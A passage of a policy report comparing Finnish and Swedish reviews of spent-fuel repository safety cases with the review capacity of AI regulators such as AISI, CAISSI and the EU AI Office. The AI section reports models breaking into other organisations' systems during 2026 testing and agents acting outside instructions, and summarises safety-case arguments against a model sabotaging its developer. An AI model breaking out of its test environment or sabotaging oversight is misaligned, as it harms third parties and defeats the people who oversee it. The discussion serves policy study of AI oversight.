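On the day of the court's opinion, SKB's managing director acknowledged that the company had not fully answered the court's questions (SKB, *The Land and Environment Court's statement in the environmental licensing process*). The environment minister said there would be no decision in 2018 (International Panel on Fissile Materials, *Diverging recommendations on Sweden's spent nuclear fuel repository*, 2018). SKB then provided the answer the court had asked for in *Supplementary information on canister integrity issues* (Hedin, Johansson and colleagues, 2019).

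SSM commissioned four reviews of this supplement, two on corrosion and two on modelling and doses. It again hired Scully and Hicks, as well as Szakálos, this time with Christofer Leygraf, a KTH professor of corrosion. In *Review of SKB:s Supplementary Information on copper canister integrity issues* (2019), Szakálos and Leygraf concluded that SKB had resolved none of the five points.

| Court's question | Scully and Hicks | Szakálos and Leygraf |
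|---|---|---|
| Oxygen-free water | At most about 1 millimetre of corrosion in a million years; no need for more research | Corrosion also proceeds inside the metal and could penetrate a canister within a few hundred years |
| Pitting | Little evidence that it would happen, but shallow pits remain unexplained | Experiments in Switzerland, Sweden and Finland had already found it |
| Stress corrosion cracking | Any cracks would grow extremely slowly, and SKB's tests could not rule them out | Together with hydrogen damage, would cause up to 40 per cent of canisters to fail within 100 to 200 years |
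| Hydrogen embrittlement | The usual form is no concern; one mechanism needs more study | The main cause of these early failures |
| Radiation | Too weak to matter | SKB had not tested it under relevant conditions |

If 40 per cent of the canisters failed early, about 2,400 would leak. That is roughly as many as in SSM's brittle-copper case, which gave a dose about twenty times the target, so SSM could not have recommended the licence if it had believed Szakálos and Leygraf.

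The two pairs also disagreed about the sauna effect. SKB argued that vapour from a hot canister would condense in the clay nearby, so little salt could build up. Szakálos and Leygraf answered that the clay at Forsmark would stay partly dry for thousands of years, while vapour escaped through cracks into the colder tunnel above. Scully and Hicks considered SKB's conclusion reasonable, but wanted a better explanation of the Swiss experiment, where chloride had increased near a heater over 18 years. They also pointed out that SKB had made its case for chloride but not for sulphide.

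Their most important criticism was of SKB's evidence on cracks. Most of the studies used a test in which a machine slowly pulls a metal bar apart in a corrosive solution. Two of five such studies showed signs of cracking, and the cracks were often shorter than a single grain of copper. In those tests, sulphide reached the metal about 10,000 times faster than SKB expects in the repository where the clay has not eroded. SKB took this as evidence that real canisters would not crack.

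Scully and Hicks objected that the test breaks the bar in less than a hundred hours, so it would not reveal a crack that needs decades to start. They wanted long tests under constant load on samples that already contain a crack. They also rejected SKB's claim that metals with copper's crystal structure are immune to embrittlement, which they said decades of research contradicted.

Even the reviewers more favourable to SKB gave SSM mixed advice. They told it to stop investigating corrosion in oxygen-free water, but also that the main test method for slow cracking was unsuitable. MKG reports that SSM gave its opinion to the Government on 30 September 2019 and left its position unchanged. Szakálos and Leygraf had dated their report eleven days earlier. SSM's staff may have seen drafts, but SSM did not publish the four reviews until November, so outsiders could not compare the advice with the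 opinion at the time.

### A field test, a thesis and a licence

In an experiment known as LOT, SKB had been heating copper tubes in bentonite at its Äspö laboratory for about twenty years. MKG wanted SKB to dig up the next packages and said that SKB had refused. SKB retrieved two of them in the autumn of 2019. SSM then commissioned a quality assurance review, Hicks, Baldwin and Scully (2021), *Review Assignment for the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority*. MKG's *Input to the SSM quality assurance review* (2020) records that SSM and Galson Sciences, while planning the review, met MKG and two KTH researchers to hear their views.

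SSM had previously checked how SKB handled such data. According to MKG's *Draft of a Report* (2015), SSM discovered in 2009 that SKB had left out some results from a long-term copper test. SKB said the results could not be correct. MKG cites SSM's 2010 quality assurance review of SKB's copper experiments for the details.

The field test let SSM check the critics' claim. If oxygen-free water had been corroding the tubes steadily, those left in place for twenty years would have lost much more copper than those SKB had removed after only a few. SSM found about the same amount of corrosion in both, and corrosion products typical of reaction with the oxygen trapped at the start (Strömberg, Calota and colleagues, 2023, *Assessment of canister degradation for the encapsulation of spent nuclear fuel*). One part of the experiment also showed fairly convincing signs that sulphide corrosion had begun,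 which agreed with SKB's view that this process matters in the long run.

In 2021 a master's thesis at Aalto University in Finland raised a question about the canister's cast iron core rather than its copper. It showed that the iron becomes harder after being deformed and heated, which could reduce its ability to withstand a further load. SSM replied that this would matter only if a second large earthquake hit the same canister, which it considered very unlikely, but it supported further study. SSM had to answer the thesis shortly before the decision, which shows how widely the Government was looking for reasons to hesitate.

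In late 2021 SSM gave the Government its overall assessment. One calculation it used assumed that all 6,000 canisters had failed by the time the repository closed. The dose peaked at about 1 millisievert a year, close to natural background radiation. This is reassuring about the worst case, but it is about sixty times the Swedish target, so SKB still needs the copper to meet it. Another calculation assumed that the clay had eroded around every canister and that sulphide stayed at a high level. Only a handful of canisters failed in a million years, because few canister holes receive enough flowing water.

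The Government approved the repository in January 2022.

### What the critics and SSM concluded

MKG argues that the court did better than SSM because it drew on many scientific sources instead of relying on SKB's material. That is unfair to SSM, which had hired critics, paid for experiments and made its own calculations. MKG's criticism that SKB was reluctant to do the necessary experiments is stronger. SKB intensified its work on the five points after the court's opinion, and even Scully and Hicks then found important gaps. SSM had been content to wait for the next phase, so some of this work would probably have come later without the court.

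Strömberg and colleagues, writing as SSM staff, acknowledge that the debate helped them understand the canister. They find no compelling argument that canisters would fail far earlier than SKB calculates, but they want continued research and regular updates of the safety assessment. They also recommend testing how radiation affects the actual canister copper, since the extra tests used pure copper.

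The evidence supports SSM on corrosion in oxygen-free water. Slow cracking is less settled, because SSM's argument rests mostly on how little sulphide can reach the copper, and the tests that Scully and Hicks wanted would take years. SSM could make that argument because its staff knew the rock, the clay and the chemistry well enough to estimate how many canisters a disputed process could affect. Few outsiders could follow the staff's reasoning, and the paper with their estimates appeared nineteen months after the court had given its opinion. If SSM had published the estimates and their caveats before the hearings, the critics would have had something specific to challenge, and the court could have seen which uncertainties mattered most.

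## Operating licence in Finland, construction in Sweden, 2016 to 2026

Posiva applied to the Finnish Government on 30 December 2021 for a licence to operate the Olkiluoto repository from March 2024 to the end of 2070. About a month later, the Swedish Government licensed Sweden's repository. The Finnish ministry asked STUK for an opinion on Posiva's application by the end of 2023, if possible. STUK gave it on 4 August 2026, 55 months after Posiva had applied, compared with about 25 months for the construction licence review.

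### An application filed while Posiva was still building

Posiva started building the underground facility in late 2016 and the encapsulation plant in summer 2019, according to Nuclear Engineering International. It began digging tunnels for the repository in 2021, the year it applied for an operating licence, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Finnish repository license review delayed again* (2025). In 2015 STUK had told Posiva to use the first deposition tunnels to prove that its rock classification system was reliable, and Posiva can hardly have finished that work when it applied. Its trial run of the whole facility, without spent fuel, began only in August 2024, eight months after STUK's opinion was first due.

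STUK nevertheless judged the application sufficient for a review, which it started in May 2022. In 2023 it announced that it would not finish that year, according to World Nuclear News' *Completion of Finnish repository review delayed*. The ministry then extended the deadline three times, and STUK missed the last one by five weeks.

| Deadline for STUK's opinion | Why STUK missed it | What STUK expected next |
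|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | The application was very large, and STUK could not always assess the material as first submitted | No "dramatic delay" |
| End of 2024 | Posiva had not completed the material and had changed its technical plans | Possibly an opinion by the end of summer 2025 |
| End of 2025 | Faulty documents, changes to the plant, uncertainties in the safety case | June 2026, which was possible but tight |
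| End of June 2026 | STUK was still finishing its assessment | Publication, which followed on 4 August |

STUK's forecasts were consistently too optimistic. It usually added that the date depended on Posiva sending complete material and making no further changes, but Posiva repeatedly sent incomplete material and made more changes. After two extensions, STUK could have allowed for this in its estimates. The delay probably did little harm to safety, because the fuel can stay in the power plants' storage pools for decades. Having that storage also made it easier for STUK to insist on better evidence.

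### Faulty documents, design changes and a new clay

STUK complained most often about Posiva's documents. Its *Statement on the operating licence for a nuclear waste final disposal facility* (January 2025) reported deficiencies and inconsistencies and said that STUK was still waiting for answers to several questions. STUK had also criticised inconsistent data in the construction licence application ten years earlier.

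STUK might have saved some time with a stricter check in 2022. In 2013 it had sent some documents back at that stage. But Posiva could not yet provide evidence from tunnels and machines it had not finished, so a stricter check would only have moved part of the delay earlier.

Posiva's design changes also slowed the work. The company altered the disposal systems during the review and then had to redo the affected documents, as STUK explained in World Nuclear News' *Licensing of Finnish repository further delayed*. STUK required a detailed description of even the smallest change, and its effect on long-term safety had to be assessed. A reviewer who has already approved the corrosion calculations, for example, has to reopen them if a change affects how water reaches the canister.

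Of Posiva's changes, replacing the clay in its original plans mattered most at the end. In December 2025, almost four years after Posiva applied for the operating licence, STUK said that the company still had to demonstrate how well the new clay would perform. SKI's SITE-94 had shown that the calculated doses depend strongly on the clay, and a clay that swells less or lets more water through could also shorten the life of the copper canisters.

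At the same time, STUK reported uncertainties in the safety case whose effects on long-term safety still needed analysis, according to World Nuclear News' *Further delay in Finnish repository licence review*. STUK had already approved most of the application, but it refused to write its overall assessment until it had received and processed three final items: the safety report, the technical conditions for operating the plant, and further analyses for the safety case. Otherwise, it might have given an opinion on a design that was still changing.

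### Supervising Posiva's organisation

STUK also had to decide whether Posiva could run the facility. Posiva had been a research and construction company, and it was about to start a production process that would last a century. STUK thought schedule pressure might lead Posiva to go ahead before it had fully taken the plans and nuclear requirements into account.

In the autumn of 2024 STUK put Posiva's organisation under enhanced supervision. Early the next year STUK began using incident investigation methods to find the causes of what it had observed, according to World Nuclear News' *Finnish regulator on track for repository decision by year-end*. Posiva's chief executive, Ilkka Poikolainen, welcomed the independent check. In its report on 2025, Posiva described work on company culture and new ways of working.

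In early 2025, some months into the trial run, STUK told Posiva to establish the status of its systems and test runs for the whole facility. STUK had not received most of the test reports for the safety-classified systems, so it could not judge the tests as a whole. Supervising the tests took STUK a lot of time.

This work required inspectors who could tell whether a company follows its own procedures and whether a machine has passed its tests, rather than specialists in copper or groundwater. STUK had partly planned for this when it trained its reactor engineers to review the encapsulation plant. But a regulator that staffs a licence review only with scientists who can read the safety case would be short of people for this work.

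### Did STUK have enough people?

STUK did not publicly blame the delay on a shortage of staff. It came closest when it called the June 2026 timetable tight for both itself and Posiva. In 2025 it also said it was looking for ways to plan and target its supervision better. Regulators have little reason to advertise a shortage, so STUK's silence is weak evidence that it had enough people. But the documented faults in Posiva's material would have delayed a larger regulator too.

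STUK and its external experts have spent more than 250 person-years on the project since 2000, according to Xinhua's *Finnish regulator backs operating license for world's 1st spent nuclear fuel repository* (2026). The total covers both supervision and assessment, so it includes STUK's inspections during the excavation of ONKALO and the construction of the plant, along with its reviews of both licence applications. STUK did not say how much of the work the external experts did.

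The total of 250 person-years also doesn't show how much work the operating licence review took. The construction licence review took about 20 person-years. If the operating licence review had used 13 person-years a year, as STUK and its experts did in 2013, it would have taken about 55 over its four and a quarter years. This is only an illustration, but it suggests that most of the 250 person-years went into following the project between applications. A government that looked only at the construction licence review would greatly underestimate the work this kind of oversight needs.

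### The licence of October 2026

STUK concluded that the facility met the requirements of the Nuclear Energy Act and Decree and that there were no radiation or nuclear safety grounds for refusing a licence. By then the ministry had settled other preconditions. Posiva had joined the state system that guarantees money for waste management, and in December 2023 the European Commission had found no significant risk to other member states.

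World Nuclear News' *Finnish regulator gives positive decision on used fuel repository* lists three conditions that STUK proposed. Posiva should carry out its periodic safety assessment earlier than usual, update the long-term safety case, and supplement some of its plans for the disposal system. STUK's project manager, Antti Tynkkynen, said initial operating experience should be used to improve operations and safety.

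The Government granted the licence on 22 October 2026, and it runs to the end of 2070, according to Demokraatti's *Posivalle vihreää valoa* (2026). World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026) gives the main terms:

- Posiva may dispose of up to 6,500 tonnes of uranium in spent fuel from the Olkiluoto and Loviisa plants, which is about 3,300 canisters.
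- It may handle up to 3,000 cubic metres of less radioactive waste and bury half of that.
- Within ten years it must give STUK a periodic safety assessment and an updated long-term safety case.
- It must specify and store the data that the State will need after the facility closes.

Posiva plans to bury at most 60 canisters a year. Even at that rate from the first day, it could bury only about 2,600 by the end of 2070. It expects disposal to continue until the 2120s, so it will need at least one more licence. STUK will have to review the repository again, with staff who had no part in the first decision.

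The ten-year condition continues STUK's practice of 2000 and 2015, when it accepted a safety case for the stage and asked for a better one at the next. This time, however, Posiva will be burying fuel in the meantime. If it reached full speed quickly, several hundred canisters could be in the rock before STUK receives the updated case. The first tunnels will provide evidence that is not available any other way, such as how evenly Posiva installs the clay in routine work. It would have been useful to require a shorter report on those results after the first year or two, before Posiva had buried many canisters. STUK's inspectors may well ask for one anyway.

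Before Posiva can start operating under the licence, it has to finish its tests, particularly underground, and STUK has to verify and approve them. STUK must then carry out a final inspection under section 20 of the Act to confirm that Posiva meets all the conditions for safe operation. In August Posiva was aiming to be ready by the end of 2026, but it gave no schedule for the start when it received the licence in October.

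### What foreign reviewers found at STUK

Two kinds of IAEA peer review are relevant to review capacity. An IRRS mission examines the regulator, and an ARTEMIS mission examines the country's radioactive waste programme. Finland and Sweden have each had both in quick succession.

STUK has done well in international peer reviews. The IAEA reported that an IRRS team in 2012 called it competent and highly credible, and thought it drew great strength from its staff's technical competence. In 2015 a follow-up team found that Finland had dealt with 26 of the 29 findings from the first review. According to the IAEA, the team also made two new recommendations to the Government: to put into law that closing a repository requires a licence change, and to support research that would maintain the country's and STUK's competence in radiation safety.

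Both subjects came up again in October 2022, when 18 regulators from 14 countries spent nearly two weeks at STUK. According to the IAEA, they called STUK "very mature and competent" and free from undue influence. They asked the Government to provide adequate legal provisions on closing repositories and to ensure adequate national competence in radiation protection. They also told STUK to keep developing its training and qualification programmes so that it would apply them systematically. Without a systematic programme, a regulator can work well while it has a few experienced people to rely on, but not after they leave.

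These missions are weaker evidence about the repository review than the praise suggests. The 2022 team watched STUK's inspectors at a radiography company, a university hospital and the Loviisa power plant, but not at Posiva. STUK had prepared a self-assessment and an action plan beforehand, and the team noted that STUK had already identified many of the recommendations itself. This reflects well on STUK's self-knowledge, but it also means that the team depended largely on what STUK told them.

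The ARTEMIS team that reviewed Finland's waste programme suggested that the Government consider assessing its resources for governing the programme and whether it needs redundancy in competence, meaning more than one person who can do each essential job. According to the IAEA, Liisa Heikinheimo of the ministry replied that the review supported Finland's solutions and offered valuable suggestions for the future. Her statement did not mention any measure to address this suggestion. Small countries find it hard to justify budgeting for a second expert who seems unnecessary until the first retires.

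### New reactors need reviewers too

While STUK was finishing the repository review, it was also preparing for small modular reactors, which would be built largely in factories. In 2022 it had discussed its readiness to license them with the IRRS team, at its own request. In 2025 it assessed a concept from the French company Calogena, finishing in December, the month the ministry's third extension became known. It was also examining a design by Nuward, a subsidiary of the French energy company EDF, with other European authorities, including Sweden's. The third phase of that project began in early 2026, according to STUK's *Small modular reactors*. Over roughly the same period, STUK was drafting the regulations for the new Nuclear Energy Act.

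There is no evidence that any of this took people away from the repository. Work on the safety case needs geologists, chemists and corrosion specialists, and reactor projects use few of them. Reactor and repository work are more likely to need the same people for operational safety, the supervision of tests and management, legal work and rule writing, and to draw on the same new nuclear graduates, who were already scarce in Finland.

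New reactors could also add to the waste work. The October licence covers only fuel from the existing plants, so fuel from new ones would need another repository or another operating licence, according to Dagens PS's *Klartecken*. The new reactors and the waste work may then need the same people. STUK would have to hire or train geoscientists some years before such an application, as it did before 2012.

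### Sweden's next review and its staff

SSM is at an earlier stage. It has to judge an updated safety assessment and the canister questions it postponed in 2018, and it will still be able to stop the project when it does.

It also has other waste facilities to deal with. SKB plans a plant at Oskarshamn to combine the existing fuel store with a facility for encapsulating the fuel in canisters, and a smaller repository, SFL, for long-lived waste less radioactive than spent fuel. An ARTEMIS team of eight experts reviewed the whole programme in April 2023. In the IAEA's *Integrated Review Service for Radioactive Waste and Spent Fuel Management* (2023), the team suggested that SSM consider starting a forum with SKB and the waste owners to work out in good time what waste SFL could accept.

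The suggestion is sensible, because companies have to package waste long before the repository exists, and repackaging it would be expensive. But it brings the regulator into the design of a facility that it will later judge. Heinonen's question about how close a regulator should get to an applicant would arise here too. SSM already compiles Sweden's national plan for nuclear waste, most of which is SKB's own plan. The ARTEMIS team wanted the national plan to be used to monitor progress, which would give SSM a more independent role.

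The team was very positive about the programme as a whole. It identified the development of KBS-3 as a good practice and thought that Sweden met the highest standards for waste from nuclear power. The team was assessing policy and planning and did not review the safety case.

Five months after an IRRS mission found SSM short of qualified staff, the ARTEMIS team suggested that the Government, rather than SSM, improve national coordination to maintain the competence of everyone responsible for nuclear waste, including SKB and the waste owners. That makes sense because the regulator and the companies recruit from the same small pool. If SSM fills its vacancies from SKB, the shortage moves to SKB, and SSM has to keep its new employees away from their own earlier work.

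SSM's staff turnover was 14 per cent in 2023, or about 40 departures from a staff of 295. If departures continued at that rate and were spread evenly across the staff, a core group of 15, the size it was in 2014, would have only about five of its original members left after a review as long as the one from 2011 to 2018. More might remain, because specialists may stay longer than other staff. But with five left, SSM could easily have nobody who remembered why the group had downgraded a particular issue.

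Finland also appears to have changed project managers during its review. Päivi Mäenalanen spoke as STUK's project manager in 2023, and Tynkkynen did so by late 2024. STUK did not link this to the delays.

Both countries can draw on foreign colleagues, but that group is small too. One of the eight members of the ARTEMIS team in Sweden was Kai Hämäläinen from Finland, almost certainly the STUK official who had written with Heinonen about the review of Posiva's construction licence application. A Swedish reviewer, Lars Axelsson, had been on the IRRS team at STUK. Both men knew the KBS-3 design and what a small regulator can do, but a peer review by a neighbouring country that uses the same design and many of the same consultants is not fully independent.

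SSM has also kept some expertise by hiring a former consultant. Michael Egan of SSM introduced the Swedish system to the ARTEMIS team in October 2022. He is presumably the Michael Egan who reviewed SKB's work as a consultant in 2003 and again for SR-Can. SSM thus has an employee who has followed SKB's work for two decades, but it can no longer hire him for an outside opinion.

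## What AI regulators have to review with, 2023 to 2026

Finnish and Swedish law requires a company to prove its repository safe before it buries any fuel. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have no equivalent duty. In December 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic or Google could release a model in Britain, the United States or the European Union without a public authority first approving the model's safety case.

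Three public bodies are best placed to review an AI safety case. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and America's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) test models by agreement with the developers. CAISSI was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation until autumn 2026, when the Trump administration renamed artificial intelligence "super intelligence". The AI Office, part of the European Commission, can demand evidence by law but does not approve models in advance.

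| | AISI (UK) | CAISSI (US) | AI Office (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff (2025) | Small; no permanent head since July 2026 | About 125 for all its work on AI (2025) |
| Money | About £66 million a year (2026) | $10 million (fiscal 2026) | Comes from the Commission's budget |
| Power to demand evidence | None | None | Yes, with fines since August 2026 |
| Access to models | Voluntary agreements, usually before release | Voluntary agreements | Can require access for an evaluation |
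| Outside help | Shares its testing software with other evaluators | Companies help to build its tests | Independent scientific panel and contractors |
| Must approve a model before release | No | No | No |

### What Britain pays for

The British Government set up AISI in November 2023. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column from September 2026, calls it the world's best-funded agency for testing the newest models. According to the column, AISI received £240 million in 2025 and has an annual budget of £66 million, so the £240 million probably covers three or four years. In October 2026 the Government announced another £120 million for testing, research and technical standards (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). If AISI spent that over three years, its annual budget would grow by more than half.

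The developers have far more money. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated that OpenAI alone spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, more than fifty times AISI's present budget. The Treasury's October package also included a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic are giving it up to £200 million in credits for their models, which is more than the new money for AISI. The credits go to a different institution and may be good value, but they mean that the British Government is receiving substantial help from two companies it also wants to check.

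AISI has done well at recruiting technical specialists, although it pays less than the private sector, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. They credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. AISI also publishes Inspect, a free software framework for testing AI models, which evaluators use in other countries, including the United States. Shared software makes it easier for one body to repeat another's test, but a flaw in the software could affect every body that uses it.

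AISI measures what models can do and recommends ways to reduce the risks, according to a minister's written answer of March 2026 (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*). The developer decides whether to follow the recommendations.

### Seventeen days in autumn 2026

AISI cannot compel a company to share a model unless Parliament passes a law giving it that power. On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that AISI got its access back after 17 days.

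It is unclear how much access AISI lost. AISI wrote in a letter that month that Anthropic had made clear no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1, one of Anthropic's new models, The Tribune reported in *Build machines that serve us*. Ministers never confirmed a wider loss, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Asked about it in October, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

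A foreign government intervened. The developers had not withdrawn their agreement with AISI, but AISI had no contract or law that could hold them to it. More money would not have helped, although it might make AISI more useful to developers and so harder to exclude.

The British Government has since moved towards legal duties, but only for incidents. In October it announced changes to a cyber security bill that would cover reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses and ensure that someone can review them properly (Infosecurity Magazine, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*). The 2026 Budget added £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate AI agents that act outside their instructions, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with little human direction. These measures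 would help the Government learn from failures but would not let it see a developer's safety argument beforehand.

### What one test can check

On 12 October Narayan confirmed that AISI was evaluating Google's Gemini 4 Argon before its wider release. He said the evaluation was meant to identify risks early and to test the model's safeguards. It was still under way, so he reported no results.

An outside body with this kind of access can set the model tasks in subjects such as cyber security and biology, and compare its performance with that of earlier models or human specialists. It can also try to get the model to give help that it is supposed to refuse. If testers succeed, they have shown that a safeguard is weaker than Google thought, and the company can still fix it before most users have the model.

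If the testers fail, they have shown much less, because another team with more time might succeed and Google may change the model or its safeguards after the test. Tests of the finished model also reveal little about how the company trained it, who inside the company could use it in the meantime, or whether staff followed their own procedures. A reviewer would need documents, interviews and inspections for that. AISI can ask for them, but what it gets depends on its agreement with the developer.

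Agents make testing harder. Sayash Kapoor, an AI researcher who has studied agent evaluation, told the Associated Press that earlier methods checked only the final result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. An agent can book the right flight and still make a serious mistake on the way, which a tester finds only by examining every step. AISI can record every step in its own tests, but once customers use the agent, the developer holds most of the records.

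Harm can also happen before a model is released. In 2026 developers disclosed several cases in which their models, during testing, had broken into the systems of other organisations, including governments. An evaluation just before release would have come too late to prevent those break-ins.

### The American centre

CAISI has tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic for dangerous capabilities, including hacking and help with weapons, according to SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months*. It received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years and not much more than SSM budgeted for nuclear waste disposal in 2023. Its budget is about an eighth of AISI's, although most of the leading developers are based in the United States.

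Congress has considered giving the centre more money. A bill that the House science committee approved unanimously in June would put the centre into law with $20 million a year, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs about $100 million. He proposed that sum in committee but withdrew it because the centre's exact needs were not yet known. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, supported more resources and said recruitment was difficult, since experts in testing AI can easily earn more in the private sector. He wants to bring them into government for limited "tours of duty". That would supply current expertise, but people who leave after a year or two take their knowledge of past reviews with them.

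Unstable leadership has been another weakness of the centre. The administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Since then the head of the parent institute has also been the centre's acting director. By August the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and Congress was asking why, according to the Associated Press in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

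The Associated Press also reported, citing two former officials, that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior officials there. An official justified the plan by citing coordination problems with the Commerce Department, the centre's formal home. Some observers think being closer to the President could bring the centre more prominence and money. Critics fear officials could alter or suppress findings that the industry dislikes.

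Nobody has shown that this has happened, but it is hard to check now that publication has ended, because outsiders can no longer compare the centre's findings with the administration's decisions.

The centre also works with the AI company Scale, which in October published DualChem, its first benchmark under the partnership (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). DualChem is a standard set of test questions or tasks that should help agencies judge the risks of using a model in chemistry. Meta, which develops its own models, bought 49 per cent of Scale in 2025. The test may still be good, but CAISSI should be able to check it without relying on Scale.

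### Thirty days under an executive order

In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a voluntary arrangement for examining models before release. It covers only cyber capabilities. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) describes how it works:

1. National security agencies build a classified benchmark for advanced cyber capabilities.
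2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets the standard and decides which models meet it. These become "covered frontier models", a term that the order does not define publicly.
3. The Government asks participating developers to let it use such a model for up to 30 days before anyone else gets it.
4. The developer then releases the model to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The order gives no public criteria for choosing them.

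The order expressly rules out any licensing or permit requirement for AI models, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (*New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*, 2026). The Government therefore uses the test to decide whether to ask for early access, and a bad result does not stop a model's release.

Mingyan Liu, who wrote the Federation's analysis, objects that one official both sets the standard and applies it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. She proposes that research centres the Government already funds, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluation standards. The centres have secure buildings and technical staff, and they do not depend on money from developers. Their assessment would take longer, but she considers the extra time manageable because the centres already work for the Defense Department. Her proposal would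 improve the benchmark but would not produce a review of a developer's whole safety case, which also has to cover biological risks, for example, and models acting against their developers' intentions.

### What the European Union can demand

The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents.

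Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties through the AI Office. It can request documents and information. If these are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model, including its source code. It can then require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts advises the AI Office and can formally alert it to a model that may pose a systemic risk.

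The document closest to a safety case is a report described in the voluntary code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025. Developers that sign the code's safety chapter promise to give the AI Office this report for each model, explaining why the remaining risks are acceptable. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, so it has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

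Signatories normally have to deliver the report by the time they put the model on the market. The AI Office may therefore start reading it on the day millions of people start using the model. The Office can restrict a model afterwards, but doing so with a popular product would be much harder than withholding a licence.

The AI Office had about 125 staff in 2025, and many of them worked on matters other than the safety of the largest models, such as promoting AI in European industry. That year it invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with assessing serious risks.

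### Voluntary audits and embedded evaluators

In late September 2026 Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's companies. According to Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026), the accord's terms include internal teams that monitor models during training and use, independent outside assessments, and an independent committee of each company's board. The committee receives the audit reports and makes sure the company deals with the problems they identify.

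The accord is voluntary, and by November the administration had not said how it would monitor the accord. Audit reports go to the company's board, so the public may never learn what an auditor found or whether the company acted on it. Federal policy may still change, because the Super Intelligence Force, a White House group that Trump announced in October, has 120 days to recommend a federal response, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

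Two developers have promised more than the accord requires. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to admitting embedded evaluators, outsiders who examine its work from inside. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match this, according to the Indian news agency ANI. An embedded evaluator could see much of what a pre-release test misses, including how a company trains a model and what goes wrong during training. But in November the Associated Press reported that the companies could still limit outside evaluators' access and do without their evaluations. Evaluators have a reason to be cautious about criticising a company that can end their work at any time.

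California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a model, they must summarise their risk assessments and say how far they used outside evaluators. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state. The Act does not itself require an audit, so a company can comply by reporting that it used no outside evaluator.

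### Safety cases that developers have written

Developers have started to write safety cases, mostly on their own initiative. In November 2024 Anthropic published sketches of three arguments that a future, more dangerous model would not sabotage its developer's work. The first relies on inspecting the model's internal workings, the second on monitoring it so closely that it could do little harm unnoticed, and the third on showing that its training gave it no incentive to sabotage that work. The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's safety framework provides for a safety case review before the company releases a model that has reached one of its critical capability levels.

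Anthropic went further in October 2025 with a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4, a model it had already released. In it, Anthropic argued that the risk was very low but not completely negligible, because the model probably had no hidden harmful goals, was not very good at concealing complicated actions, and worked under some monitoring. In a published review, METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, agreed with the report's conclusion but not with all of its reasoning.

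This resembles the review of a repository safety case more closely than any pre-release test does, because an outsider assessed a complete written argument and readers could compare the assessment with the argument. But Anthropic chose the reviewer and the subject, and the report appeared five months after the model's release, too late to affect the decision to release it.

OpenAI's September 2026 paper on safety cases for training concerns an earlier stage. A safety case at that stage might have prevented the 2026 break-ins if OpenAI had been required to explain beforehand why its agents could not leave their test environment, and if someone had been able to reject the explanation.

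A clear argument also needs evidence, and AISI doubts that enough exists. In a letter that Prime Minister Andy Burnham made public on 30 November, it wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations". The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that AISI saw no reliable evidence that these techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. A developer can test today's model but has to extrapolate to make an argument about its successors.

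Burnham responded by asking the companies to be transparent and offering them AISI's help with independent evaluation, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The companies can decline the offer. AISI is also to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami.

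## Which nuclear review practices would suit AI regulators

Rehearsing a review is the easiest Finnish or Swedish practice for an AI regulator to copy, because AI developers have already published safety cases to practise on. Following a company's work as it proceeds and charging the industry for research are the hardest, since both need a law. STUK and SSM developed their practices under conditions that mostly do not hold for AI, though a few things are easier for a reviewer of AI.

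### How AI differs from a repository

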